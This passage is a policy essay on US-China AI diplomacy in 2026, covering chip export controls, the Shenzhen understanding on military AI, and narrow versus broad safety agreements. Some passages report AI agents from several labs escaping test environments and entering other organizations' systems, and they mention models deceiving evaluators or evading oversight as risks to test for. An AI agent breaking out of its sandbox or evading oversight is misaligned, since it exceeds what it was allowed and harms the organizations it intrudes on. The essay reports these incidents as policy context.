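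In six months the AI agenda had grown from non-state actors to include incidents, testing and human control. All of these topics concern risk. In the same speech, Bessent described tariffs, farm purchases and market access as matters for the two boards.

Six days later the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. The new rule closes much of the loophole that let Chinese companies rent American chips in other countries. It requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that gives companies based in China, Macau or another restricted country more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license.

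Several linked data centers can count as one, so a company cannot avoid the rule by spreading its work among buildings. Chips already installed in a data center can also come under the rule if the owner starts renting them to Chinese customers, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license too, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

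At half their peak speed, 750 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above that size. The American limit therefore falls in the range that advocates of a narrow agreement have in mind, and it applies to the same enabling condition. However, the United States set the limit without consulting China, and it restricts China and a group of other countries but not the United States.

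Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the same rule dropped an export control on model weights. That control was part of a Biden-era regulation that the government had never enforced, so the immediate effect is probably small. Still, in November the United States gave up one of its legal tools for stopping the spread of powerful models, a goal Bessent had held in May.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that issued the chip rule, says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the text was "written by and at the direction of" Bessent's Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Bessent had complained a few days earlier about the Commerce Department's delays in restricting some Nvidia exports, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

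China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and warned of countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead. The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Neither Trump's opening remarks to Xi nor China's account of the meeting mentioned chips, Head Topics reported. But Xi said the two countries should manage disagreements they could not resolve immediately and keep them from escalating. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* interpreted this as a veiled reference to the new controls. The Chinese account also promised more cooperation on AI.

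The main AI result became public only the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" between the two countries. In the same interview, he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. He also said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they are allowed to buy under license, and that the new rule had reduced their remote access to better ones.

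Bessent is right that the understanding leaves commercial competition alone, because it restricts a dangerous use and affects no company's sales. The understanding is harder to separate from military competition. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to make decisions faster than an enemy can. If commanders must wait for a human, they lose some of that speed, and the side that has automated more loses the most.

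How much the rule requires depends on its wording, which neither government has published. Within a few sentences, Bessent said that humans would take part in any military decision AI makes, that AI must not act autonomously in major military actions, and that nobody may launch a major military operation without a human involved. The first version would require a human to take part when a drone chooses a target, while the third might allow the drone to choose all its targets once a general had approved the operation. "Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", which Biden and Xi agreed on for nuclear weapons.

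The two governments did not include the understanding in any written statement after the talks, VOA reported. According to RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026), China's foreign ministry did mention keeping AI systems "under human control", but in general terms and in a list with drug smuggling, online fraud and deportations. This makes the Shenzhen understanding weaker than the one from Lima, because if a Chinese or American general ignores it, the other side will have no agreed text to cite.

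Neither government appears to have announced any result of the AI dialogue since then, and it is unclear whether the round due in November took place separately from the summit. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How the choice of negotiators affects scope

The American experts sent to Geneva had no power to change export controls, which kept the subject out of the talks. That was also why Washington could safely send experts. A government that has already decided not to discuss a subject will pick negotiators who can't discuss it, so the makeup of a delegation may be more a result of the agenda than a cause of it.

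The arrangement in 2026 is nearly the reverse. Bessent is involved in tariffs, investment, chips and the AI dialogue, and could offer a concession on one in return for a concession on another. Trade is formally absent from the AI talks because he and his Chinese counterparts keep it out, and they could decide to add it at any meeting. One advantage of this arrangement is that an official who knows about an upcoming chip rule can judge how it will affect the AI talks, whereas the experts in Geneva could only have learned of such a rule from colleagues.

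The subjects still affect one another even though they are kept in separate forums. Before he left for Shenzhen, Trump told reporters that he did not think "you want to insult China just before you get there", and American media reported that he had put off tougher chip limits. The trade truce, which runs until January 10, 2027, also gives Beijing a reason to limit its own response. China has suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and could let the ban return. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks China should not reimpose its controls on rare earths because that would end the truce, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

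Talks are also moving faster on some subjects than on others. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on November 13 and that its working group on agriculture was to meet soon after. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told the paper that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that early results there could build trust. Even so, the two governments did not announce in Shenzhen when the tariff cuts they had agreed on in September would start.

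So far the AI talks have survived the chip rule. Xi met Trump on the day it took effect, and they still agreed to some AI commitments. This is some evidence for insulation, where talks on one issue continue despite a dispute on another. But it is one case, only a few weeks old, between two leaders who emphasize their friendship. The commitments also required so little of each side that Beijing would have gained almost nothing by withholding them. It would have more to gain by refusing a cap on training runs, and a chip rule issued three days before the signing of such a cap might well have stopped it.

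### Agendas beyond the two powers

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had urged the United States and China to talk to each other about AI before the September summit, as Infostart noted. On November 23 he called on all countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

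The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from November 9, is more modest. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to use outside testing where appropriate and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that they set no common risk limits and that neither the United States nor China signed. The Call's topics are close to those Bessent listed a day later for the bilateral dialogue, so the subject matter alone can hardly explain the American refusal.

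The United States seems to object to the forum for discussing AI. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and Washington has asked the G20 not to govern it. In a dialogue between two governments, each still decides what to do at home, which a global body with independent oversight might not allow.

In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai, warning that a few countries and companies might otherwise keep the technology to themselves. Its agenda would include safety and also developing countries' access to AI, an economic question that the bilateral dialogue leaves out. Wider access would also suit Chinese companies, whose open models are already cheap and easy to adopt in those countries.

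## The argument for covering only enabling conditions

Washington and Beijing have kept trade out of their 2026 AI dialogue, unlike the Geneva talks of 2024. The case for doing the same in an actual agreement rests on four premises:

1. Some dangers from advanced AI threaten both countries, whoever builds the system.
2. Rivals can act on a shared danger without settling their rivalry.
3. Adding trade or export controls raises the price of an agreement and turns safety into a bargaining chip.
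4. Limits on means or uses reduce the danger enough to be worth having, even if nothing else changes.

Several American commentators and the head of Anthropic defended parts of this argument in 2026, though they want quite different agreements. Only the premise about price counts against a broader deal. Even if the other three are true, a deal that also covered trade might be better if the two governments could reach one.

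### Dangers that threaten both countries

Singer (2026) argues in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that a terrorist with a capable enough model could cause a catastrophe anywhere, whether the model came from San Francisco or Shenzhen. This is hard to dispute, and even people who expect little from Beijing accept it. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Joe Biden's National Security Council, doubts that China would keep any serious promise on AI safety. Yet he agrees that a biological weapon designed with AI could be catastrophic for both countries, and that reducing such risks will require cooperation in the long run.

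Accidents are a shared danger too. According to The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development*, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all escaped their test environments within a few months this year and got into other organizations' systems. The article attributes the escapes to badly designed test environments, a mistake Chinese laboratories could make just as easily.

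Many other dangers are not shared in this way, because governments want for themselves the same capabilities they fear in a rival. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) mentions attacks through unknown software flaws, AI persuasive enough to recruit spies, and sabotage of an enemy's AI systems.

A danger can also threaten both countries while only one of them worries about it. In *China is scared of AI*, Chan (2026) writes that Chinese officials care more about deepfakes of political leaders, chatbots that say the wrong things about Taiwan, and social unrest. Chinese companies are working on AI that improves itself, but they have limited computing power and believe that a runaway acceleration is far off, so they have little reason to slow down, particularly while trying to catch up.

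Chinese attitudes have been changing, however. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that the AI safety framework from China's cybersecurity standards committee now lists the risks of models improving themselves, deceiving their evaluators or breaking out of test environments. The framework is only guidance. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab has run its own tests for extreme risks, and that an Anthropic cofounder called the results similar to his company's.

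In The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes that China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. But she adds that only five of the ten leading Chinese developers reported safety test results with any release over the past year.

Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation in Geneva, sees the same change but says in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that Beijing may treat American alarm as an opportunity. Chinese companies could keep selling their models around the world while the United States debates whether its own are safe.

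The premise is therefore most likely to hold for accidents and attacks by criminals or terrorists. It is less likely to hold for self-improving AI, the danger that worries Amodei most. A government that considers a danger remote may still give up something to avoid it, but probably not much.

### Cooperation between rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union worked to restrain nuclear proliferation and limit chemical and biological weapons while they were enemies. Werbach thinks they could do so because both saw how devastating some outcomes would be, such as a nuclear launch caused by a misunderstanding.

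The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons is a more recent example. Mint's *China and America must get serious about AI risk* reports that negotiators needed more than a year to agree on a principle that hardly anyone would dispute, partly because Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere. The article treats the statement as proof that the two countries can manage a risk together while competing for the lead in AI, but the length of the negotiations also shows how slowly they do so.

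McGuire draws a different lesson from the Cold War. He writes that nuclear talks between the United States and the Soviet Union produced nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened both governments in 1962. Within nine months, they had agreed on a hotline and a ban on most nuclear tests. China has never been through such a crisis, and its military strategists describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages.

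He may overstate this a little. Three years before the crisis, both powers signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases and nuclear explosions there. But neither had much to lose in Antarctica, so the treaty does little to weaken his view that agreements requiring significant sacrifices came only after a scare.

China has also broken off talks on shared dangers because of unrelated disputes. It suspended climate talks with the United States in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island. One government cannot keep a subject separate if the other wants to use it to protest something else.

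People who favor narrow talks reply that they are not counting on goodwill. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, accepts that American officials cannot take a Chinese official at his word when he claims to be testing for some danger, but says that a long technical discussion often makes clear whether the other side has thought hard about the problem. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, also thinks a pact could work without trust, but only with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

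The 2026 talks support a modest version of the premise. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes the new dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. They include no verification or enforcement and don't limit either country's AI development. So the two governments can exchange information while they compete, but it is unclear whether they would accept limits. The Cold War is a weaker precedent than it seems, because the superpowers traded little with each other and could easily leave trade out of arms control.

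### The price of adding export controls

An extra demand can prevent an agreement that would benefit both countries. Suppose, using invented numbers, that testing frontier models before release gives each country a benefit of 5 and a burden of 2, so both gain 3. China then insists on adding looser chip controls, which would benefit China by 10 and harm the United States by 10 by reducing its advantage. The package would leave China 13 better off and the United States 7 worse off. The United States refuses, and both countries miss the gain of 3 from testing alone.

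Other demands would not do this harm. If China instead asked for lower farm tariffs, with a gain of 4 for China and a loss of 1 for the United States, both countries would still gain from the agreement and China would be more willing to sign. The premise is therefore much stronger for advanced chips, where the United States sees China's gain as its own loss, than for trade in general.

Offering economic benefits in exchange for safety measures may also weaken the motive for safety work. If Beijing learns that Washington will reward safety measures, it has a reason to withhold measures it would otherwise have taken for its own protection. Singer rejects any exchange of "chips for safety", and Thorbecke doesn't want governments to trade chip access or tariff truces for promises about cross-border risks. Sheehan argues that progress on safety requires a sustained desire to solve the problem,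 so a half-hearted concession to another country won't work. He thinks the Americans should walk away if looser chip controls are all that Chinese officials want.

Sheehan's point is convincing for work that depends on effort and curiosity, such as testing models, because a ministry that tests them only to please Washington will probably do it badly. The point is less convincing for a cap on training runs, because a data center that stays below the cap poses the same risk whether its government accepted the limit out of conviction or in return for chips.

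In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) apply the rule to both governments. They argue that China should not use the talks to get chips, and that the United States should not use them to make China give up open models, which Beijing would see as a backdoor attempt to hold back its companies. This is fairer than asking only China to drop its main demand, but it would also keep the publication of weights, one of the most important enabling conditions, out of any bargain.

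All of this assumes that negotiators can leave export controls aside, which is difficult when one party regards them as the main issue. McGuire reports that Chinese companies and leaders have repeatedly called the controls the biggest constraint on their AI development. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America led China's delegation in Geneva, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Beijing seemed to view the AI talks as one part of stabilizing the whole U.S.-China relationship, much as it had viewed climate talks. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University (Tsinghua CISS) warns that the dialogue could suffer if the two governments keep responding to each other's restrictions with new ones.

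The Shenzhen summit suggested that Beijing will set aside the issue of American chip export controls when an agreement requires little of it. A limit on computing power would make the issue much harder to set aside, because negotiators would have to decide how many chips each country may use, and the controls already restrict how many China can get.

China's response to Amodei's September essay gives some idea of the problem. He wants democracies to slow down while keeping their lead "as large as possible", as quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. China's foreign ministry dismissed the proposal as fearmongering, and the state-run Global Times called it a Cold War playbook, according to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*.

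The Brussels Times adds a commercial reason for suspicion. American models' share of use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, fell from about 70% to about 30% in a year. A slowdown that also bound China would halt the race while the Americans still led. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) likewise expects China to refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

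MacCarthy and Schonander would let the two governments discuss export controls in a separate forum. That seems workable for exchanging information. To get real limits, McGuire proposes a much more aggressive approach, in which the United States would close every loophole in its controls and stretch its AI lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He argues that China would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would accept limits on its own AI. According to The Indian Express's summary of his essay, Amodei similarly thinks that widening the lead over the next three to five years could create more room to negotiate limits later.

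The Baruch Plan is a discouraging precedent for this strategy, since the Soviet Union rejected it even though only the United States had atomic bombs. McGuire's own account of Chinese military thinking suggests that Beijing would react the same way.

Timing is also a problem for Amodei's plan. He fears that AI agents could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months, long before a lead that takes years to build could change China's mind. He would start with easier agreements, so his plan depends a good deal on what they can achieve.

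### How much danger remains if the race continues

*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Amodei ranks the possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, possibly through a global standards body. A "speed limit" on AI that develops better versions of itself would be harder still. He considers a substantial slowdown of all AI development, or a pause, the most difficult.

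Testing can reduce some dangers even in the middle of a race. Singer compares it to crash tests for cars, which are required even though carmakers compete fiercely. He admits the comparison has limits. Developers update AI models after release, users discover new abilities in them, and the tests are immature. Still, a test that stops one model from helping a terrorist is useful no matter how fast the next model arrives.

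Open models make this protection less reliable, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, reports that China is moving toward keeping its most capable models closed, partly because it fears that the United States could use them against Chinese networks. If so, China is taking a useful step without a deal. But Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

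A narrow agreement does the least to reduce dangers that come from haste. The Indian Express article on the summit describes the race as a collective action problem at two levels. A company that delays a release or spends heavily on safety gives its competitors an advantage, and a country that restrains its companies does the same for rival countries. A ban on AI-assisted biological weapons leaves these pressures in place.

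Time probably matters most for preventing loss of control. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to make models safer. Bans on particular uses would not give them that time. Tests before release would give them some if a failed test delayed a model's release, but the developer could still use the model internally to build the next one.

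A limit on the speed of self-improvement would help more. Amodei argues that slowing it from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage, and he compares this to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but let each country keep its deterrent. The first such agreement, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers, but both countries kept putting more warheads on each missile. Developers under an AI speed limit could similarly put their effort into whatever the limit didn't measure.

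Military competition would continue too, although narrow rules could prevent some of the worst accidents. Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University propose several such rules in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would also protect energy, finance and healthcare, and wants both governments to define "meaningful human control" the same way, so that they cannot use the same phrase to justify different levels of automation.

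Some defenders of narrow talks hope the talks will calm the race indirectly. Sheehan writes that leaders who lack information about the other side's safeguards will assume it has abandoned safety altogether. Better information could correct that assumption and weaken one strategic driver of the race without obliging either side to slow down. But it could also strengthen that driver if officials discovered that their rival really was neglecting safety. Thorbecke also observes that American AI companies seem to feel the most pressure from one another, which no exchange between governments would relieve.

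An agreement that only partly reduces the danger is better than no agreement, unless it persuades governments that they have solved the problem and can stop looking for stronger measures. Sheehan acknowledges that his approach may prove insufficient, and in that case he would want governments to adapt quickly.

### Whether a narrow agreement should bind anyone

An agreement can cover few subjects and still demand a great deal. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is narrow but would shut down most frontier training. The dialogue Scott Bessent described in November is also narrow, but *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that it contains no commitment to slow AI development. So people who agree on leaving trade out can still disagree about nearly everything else.

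MacCarthy and Schonander want experts to compare how they find and reduce a short list of technical risks, without any negotiation. Neither government's decision to adopt a safeguard would depend on whether the other had adopted it. MacCarthy and Schonander rule out a treaty and even shared norms as aims, though they accept that less formal understandings might emerge. They think the 2024 nuclear statement worked this way, because both sides already wanted to keep humans in control and had to negotiate only the timing and setting of the announcement. The November understanding on military AI looks fairly similar.

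They contrast their approach with McGuire's, which they present as an attempt to turn the dialogue into arms control. McGuire's essay is more cautious than this suggests. He wants an agreement that constrains China, and he accepts modest constraints on American AI, but he considers an effective agreement unattainable for now. He would limit any current talks to safety and keep export controls off the agenda while tightening those controls.

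Sheehan calls his approach "AI safety in parallel" and regards binding agreements as a bonus. *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (Gewirtz and Sheehan, 2026) is written for two governments that are not ready to slow down but still have plenty to discuss. An apparent translation in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo sets out an agenda. Experts would exchange methods of testing for abilities that neither government wants AI to have, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or evading human oversight. The two governments would also agree on how to communicate in a crisis. This agenda, too, requires neither trust nor reciprocal concessions.

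Amodei wants more than an exchange of methods. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he again calls for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

| Author | Subject of the talks | What the two sides would owe each other | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer | Extreme risks, starting with how to test for them | No fixed obligation at first | No trade of chips for safety |
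| MacCarthy and Schonander | A short list of technical risks | Nothing | Separate talks, if any |
| Sheehan | Safety practices and testing | Nothing for now; binding agreements would be a bonus | Not open to bargaining |
| Thorbecke | What each side fears and how it manages the risk | Mainly information, with guardrails both can accept | Not open to bargaining |
| McGuire | AI safety only | Nothing yet; later, constraints on both | Tighter, and outside the talks |
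| Amodei | Dangerous uses, testing and the speed of self-improvement | Mutual limits, starting with the easiest | Kept in place and strengthened |

How much an agreement should bind its parties depends on whether restraint benefits a country that acts alone. A laboratory that keeps its agents inside their test environment protects itself whatever its rivals do, so sharing better methods may be enough. A country that slows down alone gives up progress and gives its rival a chance to get ahead. It would want firm evidence that the rival was slowing down too, and this is where Wagman's enforceable brakes are needed.

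The stronger an agreement's obligations, the harder it is to leave trade out. A binding speed limit on AI development would require China to stop catching up. Before accepting one, China would surely want to know what would happen to the export controls that help keep it behind.

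## The argument for covering economic and strategic drivers

People who want a wider agreement share the fear behind the narrow one, that someone will build a dangerous system in a hurry. But they would also try to reduce the hurry. Their case rests on four premises:

1. States and companies take risks with AI because they expect commercial or strategic gain.
2. An agreement that leaves those gains in place gives each party a standing reason to evade it.
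3. Effort that a limit blocks in one place moves to another, for example from larger training runs to better algorithms or heavier use of existing models.
4. An agreement can change some of these drivers.

The argument depends most on its last premise. Without it, the other three are reasons for pessimism about narrow agreements, but they leave negotiators with nothing to add.

### Taking risks for gain

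In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than removing any risk through oversight. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that America would lose to China without it, but it never became law. Google asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models, and OpenAI argued that such laws could undermine national security.

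Beijing also loosened its rules in 2023, when it dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance but kept security assessments and strict content controls. Baidu still waited about six months for approval of its chatbot. Abiri says he has to infer Beijing's motives from speeches and successive drafts because its internal debates are closed.

He finds the same reasoning at international meetings, where each power worries that a binding limit would hold it back more than its rival. The only firm commitment in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety is to meet again. The risk reports that the G7 countries ask of AI companies are voluntary.

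All this shows that people cite the race when they oppose rules, but it is weaker evidence that the race is why they oppose them. Abiri himself thinks the argument persists partly because it suits companies that would rather not be accountable. Such companies would probably find another argument if the rivalry with China ended.

The commercial motive is easier to establish. American companies are setting aside $725 billion for AI in 2026, according to The Business Times' *Xi Jinping vows to make AI for all*. They need revenue to justify the spending. Chatham House, a London think tank, points out that companies have commercial reasons to resist transparency rules, verification and limits on capability, especially when the market rewards secrecy and speed.

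Strategic fear can lead to caution rather than haste. Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’* reports on an article by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security. Chen named two American models as cybersecurity risks, pointed to the use of AI in the war with Iran, and concluded that China needed tighter oversight of AI.

Abiri also argues that the expected strategic gain is mostly an illusion. During 2024, the gap between the best American and Chinese models on a standard mathematics test fell from 24.3 percentage points to 1.6. If leads disappear that fast, governments are accepting lasting risks for a brief advantage, and better information might slow them down without a treaty. But his figures end in early 2025, and a lead of a few months would matter much more if AI were automating its own development. People act on the gains they expect, so the premise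 holds even if those expectations are wrong.

### The reason to evade

An effective limit on training larger models makes cheating more valuable. While every laboratory is training them, one secret run might put its owner a few weeks ahead. If the others have stopped, the same run could create a lead that nobody else is trying to close.

Suppose that a cheat gains G if undetected and loses L if caught, and that inspectors catch a cheat with probability p. Cheating has no expected benefit if pL is at least (1 − p)G, which means that p must be at least G/(G + L). Inspectors therefore have to catch half of all cheats when the gain equals the loss, three quarters when the gain is three times the loss, and a third when the gain is half the loss.

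An obligation that reduces the gain from cheating lets a treaty work with weaker inspection. This could matter because, according to Chatham House, China cannot accept inspectors who need access to confidential model weights and training processes. Defenders of a narrow agreement can answer that counting chips requires no such access, and that the treaty could also raise the penalty for cheating. The premise establishes only that a motive to cheat would remain under a narrow agreement, as it does under most laws.

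### Where blocked effort goes

American chip controls offer the best evidence on displacement, although the United States imposed them on China without an agreement. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, by the consultant Paul Triolo in The Cairo Review, traces their growth. The first broad package came in October 2022, and a later one changed the performance thresholds. Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to comply with the rules. The chip was useful for running trained models, and Washington restricted it too in April 2025. The November 2026 rule on rented chips again extended the controls to where Chinese demand had moved.

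Chinese companies also stockpiled chips, invested in domestic ones and became more efficient. Abiri cites DeepSeek, which reported training costs of $6 million for a model comparable to one that cost an American competitor roughly $100 million, although its total development costs were probably much higher. He also cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies in which those affected by the controls spent more on research and filed more patents.

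The controls cannot explain all of this. The price of running a model at a given level of ability fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, and American developers, who could buy whatever chips they could afford, became more efficient too. The displaced effort also did not fully offset the controls, since Huawei still produces far less computing power than Nvidia.

A company that is short of chips can also benefit from a competitor that has plenty by copying its models. In September, the United States accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. Under a mutual cap on training, companies would gain less from copying, because the cap would also limit the models worth copying.

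Under such a cap, developers would have spare chips and could run many more copies of their existing models. July's breakout by OpenAI's agents suggests that the number of copies can matter as well as the size of the model. Developers could also assign more people to work on algorithms, which inspectors cannot count or see in satellite images. This shift might therefore leave governments knowing less than before about what laboratories can do.

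But some blocked effort would go somewhere harmless, such as cheaper products or safety research. Negotiators can also close more routes without addressing any driver, which is why the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts research. However, each extra restriction is more intrusive than the last, and supervising what researchers think about is much harder than guarding a data center. Weakening the drivers would reduce the pressure on every route at once, including those nobody has thought of. This is probably the best reason for an agreement to cover drivers.

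### Which driver matters most

Trade between the two countries seems to matter least. China has approved no American models for domestic use, and American developers officially do not serve Chinese users, as MacCarthy notes. The leading laboratories therefore have few legitimate sales in China to compete for. Chinese developers have more at stake in the American market. By July their models accounted for close to 60% of US companies' AI use on OpenRouter, according to The Business Times. Chip sales matter a great deal to Nvidia, but other companies decide whether to release untested frontier models.

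Competition among companies in the same country probably does the most to set the daily pace of AI development. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports that over one weekend in September, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all called on AI companies to slow frontier development. These calls may have been partly public relations, but when three rivals ask for a slowdown and keep developing, it suggests that none of them feels able to stop alone. A trade deal between Washington and Beijing would leave that problem unchanged.

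An American law could solve much of this problem by binding all three companies equally. But Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown as a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, as reported in The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Abiri finds the same attitude in both American parties, which hesitate to impose strict limits at home unless China accepts comparable ones.

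Fear of a rival's lead is the most important driver for a treaty to address, because it keeps governments from dealing with competition among their own companies. A credible Chinese commitment would remove the main public argument against an American law. But the commitment would not have to concern trade, because a verified cap on training runs, which is a narrow obligation, might reassure Congress just as well.

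### Chip controls as a source of conflict

Triolo thinks the attempt to control computing power, one of the enabling conditions, has made the strategic driver stronger. In The Cairo Review, he writes that researchers first proposed limits on computing power to prevent misuse by anyone, and that American officials then turned the idea into a way to slow China. The officials feared that whoever first built AI as capable as people would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that no rival could overcome.

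Once both governments think this way, he argues, uncertainty becomes dangerous. Neither can tell how close the other is, and either might consider a cyberattack or military strike on the data centers where the other trains its best models. Taiwan adds to the risk because TSMC makes the chips there. If Beijing believed American companies were about to succeed with Taiwanese chips, it might act against the island when it otherwise would not. China has already retaliated by restricting rare earths and other minerals.

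The reasoning is plausible, but Triolo offers no evidence that Beijing has considered an attack on these grounds. He also wrote in 2025 that American policy had blocked progress on international AI safety and would continue to do so. That claim was too strong, because the two governments have since started a dialogue and agreed on an incident channel without relaxing the controls. However, neither step limits what anyone may build.

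His criticism applies to controls that one country imposes on another. It is weaker against a cap that would bind both countries, although China might still object to being held in second place.

### What Chinese officials ask for

China officially objects that the United States treats too much as a matter of national security. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun raised this objection in January 2025 in response to new American restrictions on chips and model weights. According to Shine's *China to take actions to safeguard interests against US AI restrictions*, he said Washington was depriving developing countries, including China, of their right to technological progress.

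In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a speech at July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi (2026) made the objection alongside a commitment to safety. He said AI should remain under human control at all times and, in the next sentence, asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI.

China's main positive demand is access to technology. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) calls for removing technology barriers, sharing AI infrastructure and letting non-sensitive technology flow openly. The ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025) reports that at the meeting, held that September, Ma asked for equal participation, decision-making and benefits. In *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, Sun (2026), the ministry's AI coordinator,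 called for breaking "resource bottlenecks" and opposed letting a few countries or companies monopolize AI resources. He did not mention chips, but they are the obvious bottleneck.

Chinese officials also suspect that safety is a pretext for containment. When the American agencies made their accusation about distillation, China's commerce ministry replied that Washington was using security agencies to protect the interests of particular companies. The ministry's statement, reported in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, also offers "constructive and professional discussions" on equal terms. The suspicion is understandable, since Amodei's September essay asked for both China's cooperation and continued chip controls against it.

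In November an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, came close to arguing for a broad agreement. It warned that AI might develop goals that people did not intend and could threaten human survival. It also said that repeated export controls had damaged trust, making it hard to cooperate on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment. Eight days later Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026) criticized a declaration on sensitive technologies and supply chains issued by the United States and nine partners in a group called Pax Silica.

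These are negotiating positions as well as beliefs, and events do not entirely support them. Three days after the *Qiushi* essay appeared, Trump and Xi reached their understanding on military AI, one of the fields where the essay had called cooperation difficult. Beijing also interprets security broadly when doing so serves its interests. MacCarthy reports that it has told Chinese users to uninstall Anthropic's models.

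Much of what China wants would speed up AI development. Unrestricted chip sales would remove one of China's grievances, but they would also enable larger training runs. Adding China's demands to the agenda would broaden an agreement but not necessarily slow the race. The agreement might slow it if it also limited how China and the United States used the chips.

### Obligations that would act on a driver

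A company that spends three months testing a model today may lose customers to one that skips the tests. Requiring every company to pass the same tests before release would remove the advantage of skipping them.

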